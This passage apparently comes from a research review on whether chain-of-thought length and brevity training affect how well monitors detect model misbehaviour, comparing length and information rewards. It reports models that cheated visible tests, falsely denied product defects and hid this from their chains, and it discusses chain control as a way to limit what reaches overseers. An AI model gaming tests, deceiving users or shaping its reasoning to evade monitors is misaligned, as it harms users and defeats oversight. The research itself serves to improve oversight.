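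| Olmo3-7B, ThinkPrune | −29% | 38.4% → 38.5% | 91.9% → 91.5% |
| Olmo3-7B, L1 (512 tokens) | about −70% | 38.4% → 21.5% | 91.9% → 84.7% |

Usefulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 cases, and it correlated much more strongly with consistency (0.87) than with length (0.46). When a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, even a perfect explanation of one answer is a poor predictor of the next. On a diabetes task, the original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others. After L1 training with a 1,000-token target, it answered yes about half the time for patients with prediabetic levels and a quarter of the time for those with normal levels. Its chains still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed that factor reliably.

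Anwar and colleagues found another possible side effect of brevity training in GPT-OSS-120B. After the training, the model obeyed instructions about how to write its chain 9.1% of the time, up from 3.2%. Short chains have fewer chances to break such rules, but the rate was still 6.1% after an adjustment for length. That adjustment relies on an average trend from other research, so the remaining increase is uncertain. The increase matters to overseers because a model with more control over its chain might also have more control over what it reveals.

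### Does rewarding longer chains improve monitoring?

Even if heavy shortening can hide an influence, the brevity experiments do not establish that rewarding longer chains would reveal more, because they remove text from chains that already contained useful information. A model can satisfy a length reward with padding, which may reveal nothing and could make the relevant passage harder to find.

Anwar and colleagues tested the idea directly by rewarding models for each token in the chain. They compared this with their own method, which rewards a chain for containing information that makes the model's output easier to predict. In two of the tests, the models started out with chains that seldom revealed their misbehaviour. One wrote programs that passed the visible tests without solving the problem, and the other was a customer-support model that denied product defects. The remaining tests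 asked a monitor to predict from part of a chain whether a reply to a harmful request would be safe. The table shows how well the monitor did, with average chain length in tokens in brackets. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe and unsafe replies, so guessing scores 50%.)

| Test | Before | Length reward | Information reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating programs detected | 1.4% (53) | 3.9% (233) | 37.4% (237) |
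| False denials detected | 39.5% (124) | 38.8% (374) | 93.1% (122) |
| HarmBench, balanced accuracy | 63.8% (482) | 58.6% (499) | 74.6% (429) |
| StrongREJECT, balanced accuracy | 68.1% (487) | 64.7% (500) | 73.4% (461) |
| SORRY-Bench, balanced accuracy | 64.5% (484) | 61.4% (500) | 69.8% (476) |

The coding result is the clearest because the two rewards produced chains of almost the same length but very different detection rates. The length reward more than quadrupled chain length, but the monitor still missed nearly all the cheating. The model padded its chains by copying its finished program into them, and in a longer run this copying accounted for almost all of the monitor's detections. The padding did not raise the false-alarm rate, which stayed at about 3%.

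The customer-support model filled its chains with repetitive procedural text. Of 800 responses, 216 either never finished or exceeded 5,000 tokens of reasoning, and the figures in the table exclude them.

The three safety tests provide less evidence about length than they seem to, because they capped reasoning at 500 tokens and the original chains already averaged over 480, so the length reward had almost no room to lengthen them. The lower scores may mean that the model put less useful information into the same space, but they do not show how a monitor would interpret a chain ten times as long.

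The length reward did help when Anwar and colleagues applied it, along with the usual task reward, to the GPT-OSS-120B they had trained to be brief. There it was competitive with their own method at restoring monitorability. This model had written fuller explanations before, so encouraging length could bring them back. The rating is also higher when a chain includes every step of the reasoning, which is easier in a longer chain. A length reward may therefore repair some of the damage from a brevity penalty without making a model disclose things it did not tend to write before the penalty.

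Allowing longer responses in training can also reduce monitorability. Xiong and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics with limits of 4,096, 6,144 and 8,192 tokens. As the limit rose, the model's average monitorability score fell from 0.36 to 0.34 and then 0.29, although its task performance improved slightly. The largest drop was on questions about code, from 0.47 to 0.30. Xiong and colleagues suggest that longer training responses encourage diffuse or redundant reasoning. The result is evidence against the idea that allowing longer responses always makes a model easier to monitor. However, it comes from one small model, and raising the limit encourages long reasoning less strongly than rewarding length does.

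Developers can get additional reasoning in a more targeted way by asking for it afterwards. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions about the property of interest, such as whether they had used a hint meaningfully, and let the monitor read the new chains. This generally improved monitorability, especially at low reasoning effort, and repeating the question helped further. Showing the monitor only the follow-up answers helped less. The results are preliminary, but the method needs no length reward, and the model generates the extra tokens only when a response needs closer inspection.
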